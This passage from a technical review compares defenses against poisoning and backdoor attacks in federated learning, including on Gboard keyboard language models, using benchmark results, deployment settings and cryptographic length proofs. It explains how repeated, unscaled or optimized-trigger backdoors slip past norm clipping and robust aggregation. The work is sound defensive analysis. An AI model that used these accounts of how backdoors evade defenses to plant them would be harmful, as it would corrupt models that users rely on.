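| Rule | Single round, CIFAR-10 | Repeated, CIFAR-10 | Repeated, FEMNIST | Accuracy without attack, FEMNIST |
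|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 26.4% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 85.6% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 68.2% |

Clipping stopped the single-round attack completely. With η = 0.1 and a clipping threshold of τ, one round can move the model by at most 0.1 × τ, even if every client in that round is malicious. An attacker who knew the threshold couldn't exceed this limit, so the result should also hold against adaptive attackers.

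Clipping did little against the repeated attack. A malicious client that trains on a mixture of poisoned and normal pictures sends updates about as long as honest ones, so the server has almost nothing to clip. Honest training doesn't directly correct the backdoor. Over 300 rounds, the CIFAR-10 server receives about 300 malicious updates, which together can move the model by up to 3 × τ, thirty times the limit for a single round.

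With clipping, the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed above 50 percent for 127 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 263 under plain averaging. Clipping also cut the distributed trigger's success rate there from 37.8 to 9.5 percent. On FEMNIST, it made no real difference to the fixed trigger. The success rate was 1.7 points higher with clipping, but the benchmark reports one number per setting and no measure of spread, so a gap that small means little.

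A tighter threshold might have done better. The paper doesn't state the threshold τ, leaving it to the published code, so the paper's readers can't compare it with the length of honest updates. The accuracy loss of 1.5 points on FEMNIST suggests clipping already shortened some honest updates, although other differences in the training setup could also explain a gap that small.

### Why the ranking reverses

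Krum was the best of these rules against the repeated fixed trigger and the worst defense against the single-round attack on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues explain that scaled malicious updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum can pick one of them.

This explanation only works if malicious updates make up about half of the round or more. With fewer, each would have so many distant honest updates among its neighbors that Krum would prefer an honest one. If a server samples ten of 100 clients at random and ten of the 100 are malicious, it will pick five or more malicious clients in fewer than one round in a thousand. In the single-round test, however, the malicious clients all attack together. Krum's failure there matters mainly where attackers can arrange to be sampled together, for example in a small consortium, and much less for phones. On handwritten characters,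 where rounds are larger, Krum held the same attack to 0.6 percent.

Oddly, trimmed mean seems to have made the repeated attack more successful than it was with no defense. Dao and colleagues say the rule fails because only a third of each batch is poisoned, so malicious updates differ too little from honest ones to be trimmed. But that would explain success rates near those of plain averaging, not 20 points higher.

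The server's learning rate, η, may account for the rest. Dao and colleagues tested it separately with plain averaging and found that a higher η made the backdoor more successful during the attack but also made the model forget it sooner. Trimmed mean shows the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor had a higher success rate but lasted only 20 rounds. If the server applied the full trimmed mean in each round but only a tenth of the plain average, the difference could come from η rather than trimming. The paper doesn't list which rules used η = 0.1, so trimmed mean may be less harmful than it looks in the table.

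Without any attack, Krum lowered FEMNIST accuracy by 6.6 points and the median lowered it by more than 20. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured a loss of only 2.4 points for the median on CIFAR-10. Krum's heavier computation doesn't matter with 30 clients per round, since combining the updates took 0.44 seconds per round, compared with 0.35 for plain averaging.

Krum also failed against some repeated attacks. On FEMNIST, Wang and colleagues' edge-case backdoor succeeded 96.5 percent of the time under Krum, 93.8 percent with clipping, and 91.6 percent under plain averaging. The BackFed results therefore confirm, in a separate implementation, that clipping doesn't stop backdoors on rare inputs when 10 percent of clients are malicious.

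### Triggers that the attacker optimizes

A3FL and IBA optimize their triggers instead of using a fixed one. In A3FL, one malicious client uses its own data and the current global model to adjust the pixels of a small patch until the patch pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. It then shares the patch with the other malicious clients. In IBA, the attackers train a separate neural network that generates the trigger.

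| Rule | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | A3FL, FEMNIST | IBA, CIFAR-10 | IBA, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.9% | 60.1% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Norm clipping | 90.0% | 64.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 98.9% | 53.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 86.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Krum | 31.9% | 3.4% | 100% | 100% |

Clipping had almost no effect on either attack, partly because neither depends entirely on changing the model. Dao and colleagues measured a success rate of up to 60 percent on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning, because the optimized trigger resembles features that the model already associates with the target class. *DOPA*'s optimized trigger had a similar effect on a clean model. The attacker then needs only a small change to the model to raise the success rate from 60 percent to 100, and each malicious update can make part of that change without exceeding the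 clipping threshold.

A3FL was weaker on FEMNIST, whose small grayscale images leave the attacker less room to optimize. IBA was hardly weaker there, so small images don't reliably protect against these attacks.

The attacks face practical obstacles that the success rates don't reflect. IBA's malicious clients keep training the trigger generator until it works well enough on their own data, which could take a phone so long that the server drops it from the round. Both attacks also need the malicious clients to agree on a trigger.

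More elaborate defenses didn't do much better. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum let A3FL through 60.5 percent of the time and IBA every time, even though BackFed gives it the exact number of malicious updates. FLAME let A3FL through 99.6 percent of the time. *BackDFL* found far lower rates for the same attack and defense, though on other data and without a server, so the benchmarks still disagree even though each uses shared code.

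### When every client takes part

FLPoison, a benchmark by Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues (2025), tests 15 attacks, including both backdoors and untargeted poisoning, against 17 defenses. It uses two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for 2,040 combinations in total. All clients take part in every round, so the results are more relevant to hospitals or banks than to phones.

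The first two result columns below give ordinary accuracy under untargeted model poisoning, averaged over eight attacks. The last column gives the average success rate of seven targeted attacks (six backdoors and one label-flipping attack).

| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
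| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |

Clipping helped against untargeted poisoning on both datasets and was the best of these rules on MNIST. It had no measurable effect on targeted attacks. These results are consistent with the earlier experiments.

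Clipping's protection is still far from complete. Without an attack, accuracy on MNIST averaged 95.1 percent over all the defenses, about 17 points higher than with clipping under attack. This loss is much larger than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues found, probably in part because full participation lets malicious clients influence the model in every round.

Clipping also lost less accuracy than some other defenses when clients' data differed. On CIFAR-10, with one training step per round, Heyi Zhang and colleagues compared identical data mixtures with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5. The Dirichlet split lowered accuracy under attack by 2.3 points with clipping, 10.4 with the median and 21.9 with Krum. Bucketing, combined here with Krum, had the lowest average accuracy of all the defenses on both datasets, although it had helped in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments. This may be because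 a few malicious updates can contaminate most of the groups.

These averages can mislead because a real attacker would choose whichever attack works best against the server's defense. The worst result for each rule therefore matters more than the mean. A rule that stops half the attacks completely and fails against the rest gets the same average as one that halves the success of every attack, but it offers no protection against an attacker who can choose. BackFed reports results by attack, and on CIFAR-10 each of the five rules in its tables lets at least one attack succeed 100 percent of the time.

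### Attackers with one percent of clients

Chen and colleagues ran a benchmark with lower attacker shares, from 1 to 10 percent of 100 clients. The server sampled ten clients at random each round. At 1 percent, the single malicious client took part in about 200 of the 2,000 training rounds on images and about 50 of the 500 on text and tables.

Chen and colleagues also simulated messier conditions than most studies do. Clients' data differed mildly (α = 0.9), slower devices trained less, and some clients disconnected before sending an update. They averaged the success rate over the last tenth of the training rounds and reported how much it varied, so that one lucky round couldn't make an attack look strong.

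Under these conditions, the backdoors became much less reliable. On hospital records, the edge-case attack worked at every attacker share, but Neurotoxin, the distributed trigger and model replacement were far weaker. On shopping records, the distributed trigger did well at one attacker share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still succeeded often on CIFAR-10 and on two text classification tasks. A larger attacker share did not always give a higher success rate.

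Chen and colleagues conclude that idealized tests overstate the risk of poisoning. Their evidence supports this for tabular data, and less clearly for images and text. It doesn't show whether clipping helps, because the server used only plain averaging. They also exclude scaled updates, arguing that scaling damages ordinary accuracy too visibly, yet the scaled attack in BackFed succeeded 99.4 percent of the time against an undefended server. This exclusion limits the benchmark to the attackers that clipping handles worst, because clipping works best against scaled updates.

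When 1 percent of clients or fewer are malicious, the evidence on clipping still comes from single studies, such as *DOPA* and the experiments by Wang and colleagues. BackFed uses 10 percent, which is about 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning and 1,000 times their figure for model poisoning. A simulation with 100 clients can't get close to these figures, because one client is already 1 percent. BackFed's larger datasets have enough clients to do so. In its collection of tweets from 660,120 users, a 0.1 percent share would be 660 malicious accounts.

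On text, Dao and colleagues tested only model replacement, using tweets and Reddit comments, again with 10 percent of clients malicious, and reported no runs with a defense. The backdoors succeeded more than 95 percent of the time and still worked 200 rounds after the attack. Clipping would probably have stopped much of the damage, since model replacement depends on scaling, but the benchmark didn't test clipping against repeated, unscaled attacks on word prediction, the task most relevant to phone keyboards.

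Results at 10 percent don't translate directly to lower shares, because the attacker's total push is roughly proportional to M. At 0.1 percent, the push would be about a hundredth of what the same attack achieves in BackFed. A backdoor would still work only if it needs less than that, and neither BackFed nor FLPoison measures how much push each backdoor needs. Optimized triggers are the exception, because Dao and colleagues measured a success rate of up to 60 percent before any poisoning, and that rate doesn't depend on M.

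## What deployed systems show

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that federated applications used only plain averaging to combine updates in practice, because it was so efficient. If so, real systems had no defense against a single scaled-up update. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that a Google team trained production language models for the Gboard keyboard with clipped updates and added noise as early as 2020. Both accounts can be right if the phones do the clipping, because the server then still takes a plain average of the updates it receives.

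### Google's published settings

Xu and colleagues describe more than twenty language models that Gboard uses for suggestions and corrections, each a small recurrent network with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights. The server waits for at least 6,500 phones per round, and training takes 430 to 3,600 rounds.

Each language and region has its own model, trained only on phones that use it. Xu and colleagues estimate that these pools range from 0.8 million phones in Portugal to 16.6 million in Brazil, far fewer than the billion installations in the earlier cost argument. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, an attacker would pay about $208,000 for 1 percent of the Portuguese pool.

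The only clipping threshold Google gives is 5, for the British English next-word model. Each phone reported whether its update was shorter than the current threshold, and the server adjusted the threshold until about half of them were. It settled near 5, which is therefore close to the median length of honest updates. A threshold this tight meets one of the main conditions for clipping to work. Google fixed the threshold in advance for the final runs because the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds when the threshold was adjusted during the real training run.

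With a noise multiplier of 7, a clipping threshold of 5 and 6,500 phones per round, the noise was about 0.0054 per weight. Test runs with 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54 had the same noise per weight and reached similar accuracy. The larger rounds gave a much stronger privacy guarantee but needed 13 times as many phones.

Google adopted clipping because a formal privacy guarantee requires a limit on how much any phone can contribute. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) also presents the keyboard's protections as privacy technology. Since 2023, Google has required differential privacy for every new Gboard language model. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) count more than thirty such models in *Federated Learning in Practice*. They also describe an Android text-selection model whose noise is too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so at least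 one product has used something close to weak noise.

The public evidence comes almost entirely from Google. Daly and colleagues name Apple and Meta as operators of large federated systems but give no thresholds or noise levels for them. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024), Google researchers wrote that they knew of only two differentially private algorithms actively used to train language models in production federated systems.

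### The phone clips its own update

In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, each phone clips its update before sending it. This is enough for privacy, because a misbehaving phone doesn't weaken the guarantee for the others. Against poisoning, clipping on the phone has the same weakness as a cap on each client's data, because a model poisoner can skip it. Xu and colleagues don't describe any check by the server.

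If every phone did clip its updates, the published settings would tightly limit how far an attacker could move the model. The British English model trained for 980 rounds, so with M = 0.1 percent of phones malicious, all malicious updates together could move it about as far as one round of honest updates could if they all pointed in the same direction. With M = 0.01 percent, the limit would be a tenth of that.

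However, Google's system doesn't sample phones uniformly, so malicious ones could take part more often than others. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, followed a Japanese model through 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. If an attacker held 0.1 percent of the available phones, kept them ready all the time, and all of them took part, they would make up about 0.4 percent of the participants.

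A timer limits how often a phone may return to training, usually to once every two to six days. But the timer runs on the phone, so a model poisoner might be able to bypass it.

### Why secure aggregation favors clipping

Individual updates can reveal what people typed. Suliman and Leith (*Two Models are Better than One*, 2022) recovered words and even sentences from updates to Gboard's next-word model, even when noise was added on the phone. Secure aggregation limits this risk by showing the server only the sum of the updates. Google used it for two of the models that Xu and colleagues describe, but it made training notably slower.

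Each client adds a secret random number, called a mask, to every weight in its update. The clients choose the masks so that they cancel in the sum, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like a clock. Suppose it wraps at 100 and three clients hold the values 3, 4 and 5. Their masks are 61, 72 and 67, which add up to 200 and so count as zero. The clients send 64, 76 and 72, each of which looks random on its own. The total is 212, which wraps to 12, the sum of the original values. If a client drops out, the remaining clients help the server remove the masks that no longer cancel.

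The median and Krum compare clients' updates. If the updates are masked, this comparison would require general-purpose cryptography among the clients, which Lycklama and colleagues consider too resource-intensive to be practical. Clipping applies to one update at a time, so each client can clip its own update before masking it.

However, the mask also hides whether the client clipped. The wrap-around limits how much a cheating client can add, but only very loosely. In the encoding that Xu and colleagues describe, with a clipping threshold of 5 and 4.4 million weights, one cheating phone could move the average by a distance of about 150, while all 6,500 phones together could move it by only 5 if they clipped.

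### Proving that an update is short

RoFL, a system built by Lycklama and colleagues, lets the server check the length of an update it can't see. Each client rounds its weight changes to small integers and then proves the update's length to the server.

1. For each integer w, the client sends gʷ × hʳ and gʳ, where g and h are public and r is the client's mask. The powers belong to a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to work back to w. This is called a commitment, because the client can't later claim a different w.
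2. The client adds a proof that each w is below a limit. The server can check this proof but learns nothing else about w.
3. The client commits to the square of each w and proves that it used the right square.
4. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them, so the server can combine the squares into a commitment to the squared length. The client proves that this is below τ².

Step 2 is necessary because the sum of squares can also wrap around. If the arithmetic wrapped at 101, the update (10, 1) would have a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which would wrap to zero. Limiting the size of each weight prevents this.

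The server discards any update whose proof fails. It multiplies the remaining commitments together, removes the combined mask and recovers the sum.

The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For a model with 262,000 weights, a client with two processor cores needed 514 seconds to create them, and a 16-core machine needed 157. The client had to upload 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each client's proofs. Computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a Gboard model with 4.4 million weights would require about 2.4 hours of computing per round on the two-core client and an upload of 1.3 gigabytes. Checking 6,500 phones would take about 25 days of machine time per round, which the server could spread over many machines.

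Lycklama and colleagues tested two shortcuts. The first trains the model through fewer parameters, 40,000 instead of 273,000 in their larger image test. This cut the length of a training round from 106 times that of ordinary secure aggregation to 10 times, but accuracy fell from 86 to 82 percent.

The second shortcut limits each weight instead of the total length. The server checks only a random sample of weights, which it picks after the client has committed to all of them. For 262,000 weights, this cut the 16-core machine's work from 154 seconds to 9. On a text model with 818,000 weights, rounds took 1.3 times as long as with ordinary secure aggregation. However, the sample will probably miss an attacker who breaks the limit on a few weights. The shortcut also can't enforce a limit on total length, because a single huge weight could make the sum of squares wrap around.

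### What still gets through, and newer systems

Even a perfectly enforced norm bound would let some backdoors through. Lycklama and colleagues set the bound at 1.5 times the median update norm that clients reported, which a minority of dishonest clients can't shift far. An attack in a single round failed on both common and rare inputs. With one malicious client in every round, the success rate of backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10 percent, but on rare inputs it reached 50 percent after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Adding an artificial pixel pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, and the attack then succeeded on digits.

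Lycklama and colleagues argue that few attackers could sustain such an attack, because they would need to control more than 1 percent of all clients, which is hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment. But in the Gboard pools, 1 percent ranges from about 8,000 phones in Portugal to 166,000 in Brazil, so the argument is much stronger for Brazil.

In RoFL, a client that sends inconsistent masks forces the server to abandon the round and start again with other clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) fixes this with a protocol that finishes the sum whatever the malicious clients do, as long as they are few enough (at most 5 percent with the chosen parameters). It needs three exchanges between server and clients, whereas the best earlier system that could do this needed 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients. Clients do about 1.6 times as much computation, but the total running time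 was up to 8.9 times shorter. *Armadillo* also supports the same length checks as RoFL.

Some researchers want clients to prove more than the length of their updates. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a client proves that its model is close to a reference model in both distance and direction. The server trains this reference on its own clean data, so a client with unusual but honest data might fail. *ByzSFL* (2025) also uses such proofs to combine robust aggregation with encrypted updates.

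### Moving the training into server hardware

Google has since found another way to keep the server from reading individual contributions. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, instead of calculating updates. The training runs in trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of server processors that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. Only programs on a published list can decrypt the data. This stretches the original meaning of federated learning, though it fits a broader definition that Google researchers proposed in 2024.

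Daly and colleagues present the system as a gain in privacy, but it should also help against poisoning. The server's program now calculates each update, so it can enforce clipping itself. An attacker with full control of a phone can still upload any text, but can't send an arbitrary update and must choose the data before training starts. Such an attacker resembles the data poisoner that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, who corrupts the data once and can't adapt.

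Making the training program public does help attackers, who can use it to test their attacks privately. The protection also depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations.

Phones that are always available lose their advantage too, because the program can use every upload equally often. For the Japanese model, it used all 17.8 million uploads, collected in about six days.

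### Deployed conditions and experiments

| System or experiment | Clients | Clients per round | Model | Rounds | Clipping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, British English, 2023 | about 2.4 million | 6,500 | next-word prediction | 980 | 5 |
| Gboard, Japanese, older system | 35.5 million available, 8.5 million used | 6,500 | language model | 3,000 | not disclosed |
| Gboard, English, server hardware | 11.8 million uploads | 6,500 | language model | 5,000 | not disclosed |
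| Naseri and colleagues, Reddit | 51,548 | about 10 | text | 300 | 10 |
| Lycklama and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40 | image classifier | at least 500 | 1.96 to 2.81 |
| *DOPA*, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | image classifier | 50 under attack | 1.0 or 0.1 |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 20 | not given | image classifier | not given | not given |

The number of clients per round differs most. One malicious client supplies a tenth of the updates in a round of ten but 0.015 percent in a round of 6,500. The clipping thresholds are harder to compare, because the norm of an update depends on the model and on how long each client trains.

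Google also hasn't published how many phones misbehave, or whether the older system checks the length of updates in some way its papers don't describe. The second gap matters more, because clipping limits how far a model poisoner can push the model only if someone other than the attacker enforces the threshold.

### Confirmed attacks

The evidence on both sides of this debate comes from calculations and simulations, and includes no confirmed poisoning of a deployed federated system. The lack of confirmed cases isn't strong evidence of safety, because some attacks would be much harder to notice than others.

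Google would probably notice an attack that severely damaged a model, since it measures accuracy on separate phones during training and tests new models on users before release. Lycklama and colleagues expect operators to detect untargeted poisoning eventually because accuracy stops improving, while Shejwalkar and colleagues think it can go unnoticed for a long time. Both may be right, since large losses of accuracy are easier to notice than small ones. When Google replaced its US English next-word model with a differentially private one, users picked its suggestions 0.39 percent less often, and Xu and colleagues judged the two models comparable. If poisoning had caused a loss of that size, Google could easily have blamed the privacy noise.

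A backdoor is even harder to notice. Google's tests measure things like typing speed and how often people correct a word, and one bad suggestion after a rare phrase would hardly affect either. Secure aggregation also makes an investigation harder, because the server never has the individual updates.

If operators discovered and reported one successful backdoor in twenty, all ten of ten successful backdoors would go unreported about 60 percent of the time. The true reporting rate is unknown, so a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence about how often backdoors succeed. It is better evidence against frequent attacks that visibly ruin a model, which are the ones clipping stops best.
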